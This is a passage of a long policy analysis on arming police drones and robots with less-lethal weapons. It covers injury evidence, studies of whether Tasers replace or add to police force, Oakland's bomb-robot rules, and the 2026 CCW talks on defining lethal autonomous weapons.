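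Many of these people had taken drugs or had heart disease, and officers often used several kinds of force within minutes, so it can be impossible to tell what a shock contributed to a death. The official findings are not fully reliable either, because some examiners blamed "excited delirium", a supposed state of fatal agitation that leading American medical bodies have since rejected as a diagnosis.

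*Safety and Injury Profile of Conducted Electrical Weapons* (Bozeman et al., 2009) covers every Taser use by six American police agencies over three years. Of 1,201 people, 1,198 had no injuries or only mild ones, such as punctures from the darts. Three had significant injuries, two of them head injuries from falls. Two people died in custody, and medical examiners did not attribute either death to the Taser.

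The study and the news investigations are compatible, because Bozeman's sample of 1,201 people was too small to rule out rare deaths, although it does rule out frequent ones. If Taser shocks killed one person in every 1,000, a study of that size would still have about a 30% chance of recording no deaths from them. Across several hundred thousand uses, the same rate would mean several hundred deaths.

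### What changes when a machine delivers the weapon

Nearly all this evidence concerns weapons that officers or soldiers held and fired themselves. Mounting a weapon on a drone or robot changes the conditions in which it is used, sometimes for the better.

Automation could probably help most with range. An impact round can enter the body if fired from too close, and at long range it may drift off target and hit a bystander. A rangefinder measures distance better than a frightened officer does, and software could block any shot from closer than the minimum safe distance. But Haar and colleagues found that safe distances are poorly validated and vary between countries and manufacturers, so the software might enforce a limit that hasn't been properly tested. A remote pilot without a rangefinder is worse off than an officer on the spot, because the pilot has to judge depth from a flat picture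 while the drone and the suspect both move.

Most police protocols tell officers to aim impact rounds at the lower limbs. From a drone overhead, the head and shoulders are the easiest target and may hide the legs. UN Human Rights warns that firing these rounds from the air or a raised position makes head strikes more likely. A ground robot has a better line to the legs, although a child's or crouching adult's face may be at the same height. Aiming software like that in the West Bank turrets could keep the aim on a thigh, but it cannot correct the flight of an unstable round. Nor can it help with scattershot, which spreads several projectiles at once. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* attributes most eye injuries from impact projectiles to weapons of this kind.

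The harm from gas depends mostly on the dose, meaning how much a person breathes in and for how long. Several canisters released in one place raise the dose quickly, especially where people cannot get out. Software could limit how many canisters a drone releases, but a programmer would have to guess at the limit because, as Haar and colleagues note, researchers have not established which doses of tear gas or pepper spray are toxic or lethal.

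Gas poses the greatest risk in enclosed spaces. This is a problem for supporters of armed robots, because one of their best examples is a robot using gas to drive a barricaded suspect into the open. The operator may also not know who else is in the building. The injured people in the gas review ranged in age from three months to 94 years.

A Taser's dose matters too, and it is measured by the total length of the shocks. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research body, advised in 2011 that more than 15 seconds in total may increase the risk of death or serious injury. Software could strictly enforce a 15-second limit. Without one, a remote operator has a reason to keep shocking a suspect for longer, because the suspect may get up before officers arrive. But a drone cannot kneel on someone's back, so it avoids one of the dangers that the Associated Press documented, at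 least until officers arrive.

Falls are harder to control, because drones can reach people on roofs, ladders and bridges. A depth sensor could detect a ledge and block the shock, but even without a ledge, falling onto hard ground may be enough to injure someone. Two people in Bozeman's study suffered head injuries from falls.

A camera also cannot show most of what makes a particular person vulnerable. The 24-year-old in Los Angeles needed treatment to reverse anticoagulation, which suggests that he had been taking a blood thinner, a drug that makes bleeding in the brain more dangerous. An officer talking to someone might learn about asthma, pregnancy or a heart condition, but a drone pilot who reaches a suspect in 15 seconds almost certainly will not. Software that chose its own targets would have no more information than the pilot.

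### When the drone is the projectile

Some drones can also injure by collision. The remotely piloted drones that Mithril Defense supplies to schools can ram a gunman at 60 miles an hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. The Washington Times (2025) put their weight at 4 to 6 pounds, or about 1.81 to 2.72 kilograms. Sixty miles an hour is about 26.8 metres per second, and the energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed:

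½ × 1.81 × 26.8² ≈ 650 joules

½ × 2.72 × 26.8² ≈ 980 joules

Because the speed is squared, a small increase in speed produces a proportionally larger increase in energy. At 70 miles an hour, the top speed that The Washington Times reported, the drone's kinetic energy would be about 890 to 1,330 joules. It may well fly more slowly in a school corridor.

A beanbag fired from a shotgun typically weighs about 40 grams and travels at about 80 metres per second, according to manufacturers' specifications, which gives it roughly 130 joules of kinetic energy. Older plastic bullets carried more. *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile*, a case report with a review of chest injuries, lists one that weighed 134.5 grams and travelled at 69.4 metres per second, giving it about 324 joules. Injuries linked to it included broken ribs and bruised lungs and hearts. The ramming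 drone has two to three times the energy of that bullet and five to seven and a half times that of the beanbag.

Energy alone is a poor guide to injury, because injury also depends on the area that absorbs the impact. A common 9-millimetre pistol bullet carries around 500 joules, less than the drone, but is far deadlier because it concentrates that energy on less than a square centimetre. The plastic bullet, about 37 millimetres across, spreads its 324 joules over roughly 11 square centimetres, or about 30 joules per square centimetre. If the drone struck flat with a surface of 300 square centimetres, a plausible area for something the size of a shoebox, it would deliver only 2 or 3 joules per square centimetre. But if a corner or a motor housing of 10 square centimetres took the whole impact, it would deliver 65 to 98 joules per square centimetre, well above the plastic bullet's 30.

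A breakable frame softens the impact. Bending and snapping plastic absorbs energy that would otherwise go into the body, and crumpling makes the collision last longer, which lowers the peak force. But the battery is heavy and does not crumple much, and broken propellers can cut. The drone also has at least five times the plastic bullet's momentum (mass times speed), so it is much more likely to knock someone over. Ramming a gunman is meant to do this, but it brings back the danger of a head hitting the floor.

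Being rammed by a drone is very probably less deadly than being shot with a rifle. It is not known whether ramming is safer than a beanbag round, but crash tests with instrumented dummies could do much to answer that. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the drones had been tested in simulations but never used during a real shooting.

### One mount, different rounds

People can change how they use a weapon, and with some robots they can also change the weapon itself in a few seconds, as became clear in Oakland, California, in September 2022.

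The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) describes a meeting at which police and a civilian oversight committee discussed the city's bomb-disposal robots, which a person controls remotely. One attachment, a disruptor, works like a shotgun barrel and normally fires a blank shell or a jet of water to break open a suspicious package. Jennifer Tu, a committee member, asked whether a live round would fit, and Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz answered that "physically a live round can go in".

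He first said the department did not plan to use one, then raised the case of a gunman fortified inside a house. When Tu proposed a ban on live rounds, he objected that police might need them later. The department preferred wording that would allow lethal use in "catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events", and Tu replied that these terms were undefined. Police had a serious argument for keeping a lethal option, since Dallas officers had not expected to need a robot bomb in 2016 either, but they also presented the machine as a way to reduce force.

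The two sides eventually agreed to bar offensive use of the robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Tu suspected that the police conceded because they were about to miss a deadline and could have lost permission to use the robots. Daza-Quiroz told The Intercept that the department was still looking into lethal options.

An unsigned version of the resulting order, Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26*, acknowledges that the disruptor can take a live round and prohibits loading one. Two officers must check that the barrel is clear and that the rounds are blanks. The order also forbids using the disruptor on a person, which is sensible because a blast strong enough to break a lock is not less-lethal just because the shell is blank.

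Ordinary shotguns can fire both beanbags and lethal shells, which has long been a problem for police. In 2011 an officer in Portland, Oregon, loaded live shells into a shotgun reserved for beanbags and seriously wounded a man. UN Human Rights classifies the ammunition along with the gun, so a conventional firearm counts as less-lethal only while it fires less-lethal rounds. This definition is reasonable, but an inspector cannot apply it to a robot without opening the gun to see what is loaded.

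One safeguard is to make lethal rounds impossible to load. The robot's weapon could have a barrel that no standard cartridge fits, or the robot could check an electronic tag and block any attachment that a regulator had not certified. Separate hardware is already an option for handheld weapons. In Alameda, a city next to Oakland, the police department's *AB481 2025 Annual Report* (2025) proposes replacing patrol officers' less-lethal shotguns with dedicated 40-millimetre launchers. These launchers cannot fire shotgun shells, but armies fire explosive grenades from launchers of the same calibre.

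Locks would do more to prevent mistakes than to stop deliberate lethal use, because an owner with tools and control of the software could remove them. Certifying one payload also doesn't cover everything else the robot can carry. Dallas police killed with their robot by attaching explosives to it, which didn't require a gun mount. Certification would still be worth having if it covered the whole combination of robot, payload, ammunition and software, and lapsed when any of them changed.

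Oakland's order relies on rules and checks instead, but a footnote limits it to robots that people control directly and excludes autonomous or partly autonomous ones. Its ban on live rounds would therefore not apply to a robot that used software to aim or fire. California law would still require the police to get local approval for how they use military equipment, so the city would have a chance to write a new rule if someone noticed that the order did not cover these robots.

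## Whether these weapons replace gunfire or add to the use of force

Supporters of armed police drones expect officers to use a Taser or pepper spray instead of firing a gun. Critics expect police to use the weapons on people they would otherwise have handled more gently or left alone. Both can happen in the same city, so the dispute is largely about how often each does.

There is little evidence yet about drones with less-lethal weapons. American police were not using them in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (2025). The closest evidence is what happened when police received Tasers.

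### The two arguments

Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) explain the case for substitution well in *Axon's Project ION*, though they sat on the ethics board that advised Axon not to try out a Taser drone. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually need to be closer to hit reliably. That is dangerously close to someone holding a knife or a gun, so officers often use their firearms instead. A drone could carry the Taser forward while the officer stayed behind cover, with less to fear and more time to decide. American police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year, so replacing even a modest share of shootings could save many lives.

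A drone might also help when the first shock fails. *Fatal officer involved shootings following the use of TASER conducted energy weapons* (Williams, Reinhard and Oriola, 2022) examines cases in which officers used a Taser without effect and police then shot someone dead. An officer standing 15 feet from an armed man has almost no time to act after a failed shock, but a pilot can back the drone away and try again.

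The argument that armed drones would replace gunfire assumes that officers shoot mainly because they are close to danger, that they would hold fire while waiting for a drone, and that the drone would arrive in time. Brookhaven's average arrival time of 70 seconds is quick enough for a siege, or for a man with a knife in an empty car park, but far too slow for a driver who pulls out a gun at a traffic stop. Good evidence for substitution would be a fall in shootings where police adopt armed drones, compared with similar places where they do not.

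Critics argue that less-lethal robots would lead police to use force more often. The ACLU thinks police are more likely to overuse these robots than lethal ones because officers see the stakes as lower. The Congressional Research Service notes that officers regularly use less-lethal weapons on crowds and on people resisting arrest, where a firearm may not be justified. Friedman and colleagues cite reports of officers using Tasers on young children, on people in handcuffs and on people who had only argued. The critics' argument assumes that a remote weapon is easier to use than the alternatives and that rules and supervisors would fail to prevent the extra use. A rise in total force after adoption would support it, especially if the extra force fell on people who had offered little resistance.

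Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, include both arguments in one model. In the model, an officer facing a suspect can talk, use their hands or draw a gun, and weighs the time each option takes, the risk of injury to either side and the risk of being disciplined. A Taser adds an option between hands and a gun. Officers can use it instead of a gun, but they can also use it instead of their hands, or even instead of talking if a shock is quicker. Researchers call this last effect "lazy cop syndrome".

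Less-lethal weapons could replace milder force in far more cases than they could replace gunfire. Of the 36,112 uses of force that Chicago police reported between 2005 and 2015, only 733, or 2%, involved firearms. Replacing half of those would mean about 370 fewer firearm incidents. A rise of just over 1% in all other uses of force would add about as many incidents, though much milder ones.

### What happened when police received Tasers

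The most detailed test comes from Chicago, where only sergeants and field training officers carried Tasers until March 2010. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants and field training officers, who had carried Tasers all along. They assumed that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the trends before 2010 are consistent with that assumption.

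| Reported uses of force per 100 officers per month | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

The effect is the patrol officers' change minus the sergeants' change:

First period: (3.12 − 2.59) − (1.87 − 1.62) = 0.28

Second period: (2.63 − 2.59) − (2.03 − 1.62) = −0.37

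Total force rose by about 10% at first, though this result is only marginally significant, and later fell by about 14%. Between the two periods, the department bought a new model of Taser and retrained its officers, adding material on health risks and officers' legal liability. Ba and Grogger conclude that training appears to matter.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 14% fall is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Patrol officers used about as much force after 2012 as they had before 2010. The estimate is negative because sergeants used more force, and it holds only if patrol officers' use of force would have risen as much without Tasers. But sergeants went through the retraining too, and their Taser use dropped sharply while their use of other force rose. The early 10% rise may be overstated because of how Chicago recorded force. The city required a report for every Taser use, but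 not for simply holding and handcuffing someone who had only run away, unless that person was hurt or claimed to be. An officer who used a Taser instead of a hold would therefore appear to have added an incident.

Ba and Grogger found no significant change in firearm use in either period, a result critics of Tasers often cite. It is evidence against a large fall in the first two and a half years. For the later period, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth. Even 733 firearm incidents were too few to show whether Tasers had replaced some firearm use.

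Officers benefited more clearly than suspects. Before 2010, patrol officers were injured in 32% of incidents, and Tasers cut that rate by 6.5 percentage points in the first period and 4.5 in the second. Suspects' injuries did not change significantly. The police withheld data on how serious the injuries were, so a shift from broken bones to bruises would go undetected.

In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues tested how the presence of a Taser affects everyone at the scene. They worked with the City of London police, who cover London's financial district. Over a year they randomly assigned a Taser-carrying officer to 400 shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one. Officers with Tasers used force 48% more often, and Ariel and colleagues put the increase across the whole police force at 23%. The officers with Tasers fired them only twice, so nearly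 all the extra force was something else, such as handcuffing, restraint or irritant spray.

The University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, calls the proposed explanation the "weapons effect", in which seeing a weapon makes some suspects more aggressive and officers respond with more force. The researchers point to six assaults on officers during Taser shifts, compared with three during other shifts. But if each assault had been equally likely in either group, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Suspects' injuries did not rise, and complaints fell.

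Friedman and colleagues also point out that the trial randomised shifts but not which officers carried the Tasers, so more aggressive officers may have trained for them first. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected in PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that the City of London force is small and unusual, with fewer than 700 officers. The trial also could not test whether Tasers replace gunfire, because most British police carry no gun.

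The evidence that Tasers replace gunfire comes from a training exercise and from the courts. Ba and Grogger describe an experiment by Sousa and colleagues in which 64 officers, half of them equipped with Tasers, went through simulated confrontations. Faced with a potentially lethal threat, 17 of the 32 officers without Tasers fired their guns, compared with seven of the 32 with Tasers. Nobody was in real danger, so officers may have been more willing to risk using the Taser than they would be on the street.

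American appeals courts differ over when using a Taser counts as excessive force, and some have changed their position. *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (Monroe, Hatz and Eck, 2025) found that when courts became more restrictive, police in the affected states shot and killed more people than a comparison with other states would predict. Such rulings do change how often police use Tasers. After one that covered five states, Taser use fell by 47% in Baltimore and 95% in Norfolk, Virginia, according to Insurance Journal's *How Civil Immunity Lawsuit Led to Limits on Taser Use* (2017).

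This is the best evidence for substitution, but the country has only a dozen regional appeals courts, so another change in one region at the same time could distort the result. Taking a weapon from officers who rely on it may also have a larger effect than giving it to officers who are used to working without it. The finding is consistent with Chicago's, whose margin of error allows for a substantial fall in shootings.

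### Fewer injuries per incident

A larger group of studies is about who gets hurt when police use force. In *The effect of less-lethal weapons on injuries in police use-of-force events*, MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith (2009) analysed 24,380 incidents from 12 American departments. After they adjusted for other differences between cases, a suspect's odds of injury were 65% lower when officers used a Taser and 69% lower when they used pepper spray. In two departments, monthly injuries fell by 25% to 62% after Tasers arrived.

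Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies in *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*. Four of the studies looked at what happened after police adopted such weapons. Three of these reported 30% to 78% fewer injuries to suspects, while the fourth reported 6.4 times as many sudden deaths in custody in the first year. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence weak, partly because police forces count injuries so differently.

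Most of these comparisons are between Tasers and fists, batons or dogs, so they provide little evidence about gunfire. They can also make Tasers look safer where officers overuse them because, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, officers who use Tasers freely in low-risk cases will injure a smaller share of the people they use them on. If injuries per incident fall by a fifth but incidents rise by 30%, total injuries still rise by about 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Ba and Grogger report that the Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after, although nobody has shown that Tasers caused the rise.

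### How many added uses cancel one avoided shooting

Some added force might be a price worth paying for fewer shootings. How much depends on the risk of each. Let G be the chance that a police shooting seriously harms the person targeted, and L the chance that one less-lethal use does. Substitution saves G − L, because the person still gets a shock or a face full of pepper spray. Every added use costs L. The number of added uses that cancels one avoided shooting is therefore:

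(G − L) ÷ L

All the inputs below are assumptions. The 58% is the share of Chicago firearm incidents in which the suspect was injured (officers often miss), and using it here assumes that every such injury was serious. The 30% risk of death is a round guess. Two of the less-lethal figures come from *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024), a study of 2,348 incidents at 17 American agencies. Another comes from Bozeman's study of 1,201 people.

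| Harm counted | Risk in a shooting | Risk in a less-lethal use | Added uses that cancel one avoided shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58% | 11% (Tasers, Petersen and colleagues) | 4 |
| Serious injury or death | 58% | 2% (pepper spray, Petersen and colleagues) | 28 |
| Serious injury or death | 58% | 0.25% (Tasers, Bozeman) | 231 |
| Death only | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
| Death only | 30% | 1 in 10,000 | 2,999 |

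The two Taser figures differ more than fortyfold, mainly because they count different things. Petersen and colleagues counted anyone who went to hospital or died, while physicians in Bozeman's study judged how severe each injury was. Many of the hospital cases were surely less serious than a gunshot wound, so the figure of four is too pessimistic. The figures for deaths may be too optimistic. In *Mortality Classification for Deaths With Nonfirearm Force by Police, 2012-2021*, Feldman, Lloyd and Solomon (2025) examined 940 deaths and found that only 42.6% of the official cause-of-death statements mentioned force. If the true risk of death were 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the break-even point would fall from 299 added uses to 149.

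Chicago gives a rough idea of the real ratio. After the retraining, the policy led to an estimated 0.511 more Taser incidents and 0.016 fewer firearm incidents per 100 officers per month, or about 32 more Taser incidents for each firearm incident avoided. The firearm estimate is so uncertain that the true effect may be zero, and many of the 32 Taser incidents replaced other kinds of force. A ratio of 32 is above the break-even point at a 2% risk and far below it at 0.25%, so the conclusion depends on injury data that police forces do not collect consistently.

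The table counts one person per use, which is wrong for gas. If a drone drops tear gas on 200 people and each faces a 2% risk, the expected harm offsets the benefit of about seven avoided shootings. The 2% figure comes mostly from handheld spray, and the risk outdoors may be much lower, but the total expected harm still grows with the number of people exposed. The calculation also leaves out officers and bystanders whom a shooting might endanger, and counting them would favour the drone. It also treats harm to different people as interchangeable, although most of the people who receive the added shocks are not those who would otherwise have been shot.

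### From an officer's belt to a drone

Putting a Taser on a drone strengthens both the argument that these weapons replace gunfire and the argument that they add to the use of force. Chicago officers were injured in 16.5% of Taser incidents, compared with 53.6% of incidents involving punches, kicks or batons, which gives officers one reason to choose the Taser. A remote pilot has almost no risk of injury, so the incentive to use a Taser instead of a gun should be stronger, as should the incentive to use one instead of hands or talking.

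EFF fears that operators will lose empathy. Friedman and colleagues cite research on military drones suggesting that people on a screen can come to seem less human, and that operators who decide as a team may feel less responsible. The effect might be weaker for police pilots, who see local streets instead of a foreign battlefield. The weapons effect could also differ with drones. People have no officer within reach to assault, but a drone hovering overhead with a visible weapon may frighten or anger them more than a Taser in a holster. Ariel's remedy in London was to hide the Tasers, but hiding them on drones would make people suspect that every police drone is armed.

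How widely police issue the weapon could matter as much as the weapon itself. In an economics thesis at the University of Virginia, Podratsky found that giving Tasers to all patrol officers cancelled the gains in officer safety from having a Taser programme. A department with two armed drones, reserved for sieges, has few chances to overuse them. Friedman and colleagues proposed further limits, requiring an officer at the scene and a lock that prevents firing until a supervisor approves. A city with armed drones on dozens of rooftops would look more like Chicago after 2010, and its drones would also reach minor calls that officers might not have attended.

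The Taser studies provide almost no evidence about autonomous weapons, because they measure how officers respond to a new option. Fear and the wish to finish early can influence an officer but not software. How often software applies force depends on its settings and errors, so a low threshold would add force on every patrol. An autonomous weapon could replace gunfire only if it reserved force for situations in which an officer would have fired, and nobody has shown that a detector can recognise them.

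A trial could answer part of the question by comparing districts given armed, remotely operated drones with similar districts given unarmed ones. But shootings are so rare that detecting a 20% fall with reasonable confidence would require data on about 350 shootings in the districts with unarmed drones alone. Both groups together would have to record nearly as many shootings as Chicago did in 11 years. Uses of force of all kinds are about 50 times as common as shootings, so a pilot programme could detect an increase in total force long before it could confirm that the drones were replacing gunfire.

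### Who bears the added force

EFF expects police to use armed robots most at protests and in Black, Latino and immigrant neighbourhoods. It says police already deploy too much technology in those neighbourhoods, and that the robots' presence alone could keep people away from protests. Former members of Axon's board were also concerned about "disproportionate deployment" against marginalised communities. Several had considered crowd control and border patrol so inappropriate for a Taser drone that they saw no point in discussing either further.

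Tasers left the racial pattern of police force in Chicago much as it was, with about three-quarters of patrol officers' uses of force involving at least one Black person both before and after 2010. But if total force rose by 10% and the shares stayed the same, more Black residents experienced force. Petersen and colleagues found no notable racial difference in Taser use, but police used chemical weapons in 14% of cases involving Black people, compared with 9% overall. These findings do not cover protests. Drones could also change the pattern, because the neighbourhoods nearest their docks would see them first and most often.

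Supporters reply that a drone records everything. Axon proposed a log of all activity and a review after every use of force, and Morris cites the argument that automatic recordings can be used both to hold officers to account and to defend those who acted properly. But people still have to review the recordings. Under Chicago's rules, every Taser discharge already went to an outside oversight agency, which lacked the staff to investigate them all. From 2009 it investigated only those that involved a death, a serious injury, a child or a person over 64.

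Footage of each use cannot show bias in where police send the drones. Detecting that bias requires records of flights that ended without force, including the neighbourhood and the reason for the call. With those records, independent reviewers could estimate how often the drone replaces gunfire by judging, for each use, whether the officer could lawfully have fired a gun. They would not have to wait for hundreds of shootings. If firing would have been lawful in only one use in 50, the drone could be replacing at most one lawful shooting per 50 uses.

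## Arms treaties and the word "lethal"

No treaty in force, and no draft under discussion in Geneva, clearly forbids police from using a pepper-spray drone that picks its own targets. The Geneva talks concern lethal autonomous weapons and take place under the CCW, which governs armed conflict. That restriction to armed conflict is a firmer obstacle to covering police use than the word "lethal". The definition that states adopted in September 2026 is loose enough to include some weapons that seldom kill, so it may not exclude Tasers and tear gas altogether.

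### How the word got there

CCW members have discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" since 2014. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called on states to halt work on "lethal autonomous robotics". He probably used the word "lethal" because his post dealt with killings. The *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW records that the word has since become part of the official mandate of the expert group that does the detailed work.

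The CCW itself can cover weapons that are not lethal. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", and in 1995 its members banned blinding lasers, which do not kill.

Governments have disagreed about whether to keep the word "lethal". In a 2019 working paper, Japan wanted to limit any rules to lethal systems. Supporters of this position can cite the group's mandate, and a narrower subject also gives states less to disagree about. Switzerland's 2017 working paper included systems that injure people or damage objects without killing. The laws of war apply to every weapon, deadly or not, so on this view the word adds nothing and may mislead. It is also hard to apply, because a rifle shot may only wound someone and a stun grenade may kill.

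If a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons defined "lethal" as "designed to kill", a manufacturer could avoid the treaty by fitting its autonomous weapon with a Taser. An army could then post robots at a checkpoint and let software choose which drivers to shock.

### What states agreed in September 2026

In October 2025, Liu wrote in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the expert group might well fail to reach consensus, partly because states disagreed about what counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. The states agreed on a definition on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out this definition, from paragraph 25 of the group's report. The system must be able to find and select a target without its operator's intervention, and to engage it "in a way that results in loss of life".

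By January 2026, the chair had replaced "death" with "loss of life" in the draft text and removed a passage defining "lethal", according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). The main definition in the version then under discussion, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not mention death.

| | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
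|---|---|---|
| Main definition | Finds, selects and engages a target without an operator's intervention | The same, but capable of doing so in a way that results in loss of life |
| A weapon used only to injure | Still counts | Still counts if it is capable of killing, on the chair's reading |
| An operator who describes the targets in advance | The weapon still counts | The weapon still counts, unless personnel have picked out a specific group themselves |
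| Making and transferring weapons | States must refrain if the weapon cannot comply with the laws of war | The chair removed this clause the day before adoption |

Before the group adopted paragraph 25, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding of it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

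Taken literally, "capable of killing" would cover an autonomous Taser drone, since coroners have linked some deaths to Tasers. It would more clearly cover a robot like Oakland's, whose attachment accepts live shells, if software chose the robot's targets. The phrase would apply even when the robot was loaded with a blank.

A good argument against the literal reading is that if any chance of death is enough, almost every weapon is lethal and the phrase "loss of life" excludes almost nothing. A government with an autonomous pepper sprayer would surely make this argument, and it could add that the chair's statement is not part of the definition. Türkiye put on record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to change. A drone that can carry only pepper spray would probably fall outside the definition, but a robot with interchangeable payloads would be much harder to exclude.

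Much like the Pentagon, the chair also counted picking out a specific group of targets as a human choice, but not naming a category of targets.

Another change may matter more for police technology. Earlier drafts required a system's components to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted text requires only that they be "operating together". EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The old wording excluded the station because the battery can fire without its data. The new wording might include equipment that helps find a target. Police drone programmes are often similarly loose combinations. A domestic law that borrowed the phrase would let inspectors examine the whole chain, including the alert, where the worst errors may start, but it might also classify a city's microphones as parts of a weapon.

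### The Red Cross view

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects to the loss of human choice over who is subjected to force, whether or not the person dies. It explained in its 2021 position that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, exactly whom it will strike, or when and where. This applies to a robot armed with a Taser as well as one armed with a machine gun.

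The ICRC's main demand would make the word "lethal" much less important. For the August 2026 session, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule confining the rest to objects that are military by nature. That ban would cover electric shocks as well as bullets. The ICRC was nonetheless willing to work with the existing label, calling the definition in the July draft workable and urging states not to weaken it or reduce its scope (ICRC, 2026).

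Death is irreversible, while most people recover from pepper spray within hours, so a law could reasonably set stricter rules for a machine that may kill the wrong person than for one that may make the wrong person's eyes burn. That difference doesn't justify having no rules for less-lethal machines, particularly when software might apply a small harm to a great many people.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

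After the September session, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but that the report understated the progress states had made. The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November.

Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Türkiye told the expert group in September that its work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's count of supporters midway through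 the conference. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the CCW requires consensus. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

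The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can each still veto any later move towards binding rules in the CCW. The drafting will probably start from paragraph 25, so states have two more years to widen or narrow what counts as lethal.

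### Whether any of this reaches the police

The CCW's scope clause, as amended in 2001, excludes "riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence" and similar disturbances. The protest in Tirana and the 2016 shootings in Dallas were such events. A fully autonomous police drone would therefore fall outside the CCW whether it carried a rifle or pepper spray.

Members could choose a different scope, because the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own, but the drafts do not propose one. The December text opened with a bracketed phrase, "Within the scope of the application of the CCW". One of its safeguards would have restricted these weapons to targeting military objects, a condition that no police drone aimed at a person could meet.

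Occupied territory is a partial exception, because the laws of war apply there even when soldiers do police work. Israel belongs to the CCW, so a future protocol might cover the tear gas turrets in the West Bank if Israel joined it and software, rather than soldiers, chose the targets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that the characterisation in the group's draft excluded AI systems that only advise people on targeting. Almost every armed drone now on sale to police would be excluded for the same reason, even under a treaty that applied to policing.

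The deleted clause on manufacture and transfer could have had more influence in peacetime. Under it, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. Some manufacturers sell to both armies and police. The chair removed the clause on 3 September. He explained that some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations (United Nations, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons.

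The UN General Assembly has a parallel discussion that need not be bound by the consensus rule or limited to armed conflict. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against, which led to consultations in New York the following May. A majority of the Assembly could open negotiations on a treaty that covered police as well as armies. However, the resolution's title still refers to "lethal" autonomous weapons, and the consultations were not treaty negotiations.

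A General Assembly treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States could stay out. Covering the police might also reduce support, since some of the 98 governments may accept limits on their armies more readily than limits on how they handle crime and protest. The Assembly is still the more promising route for rules on police machines, but supporters would first have to persuade governments to include police use in the talks.

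### The Pentagon's rule

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, so it also applies to a military robot armed with a Taser. Sari (2026) cites the version of 25 January 2023, which was still the reference point when the Pentagon began its review in 2026. That review could change these rules.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, whether or not they are lethal, along with certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. It also exempts autonomous weapons that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". An example would be a device that jams the radio link of an approaching drone.

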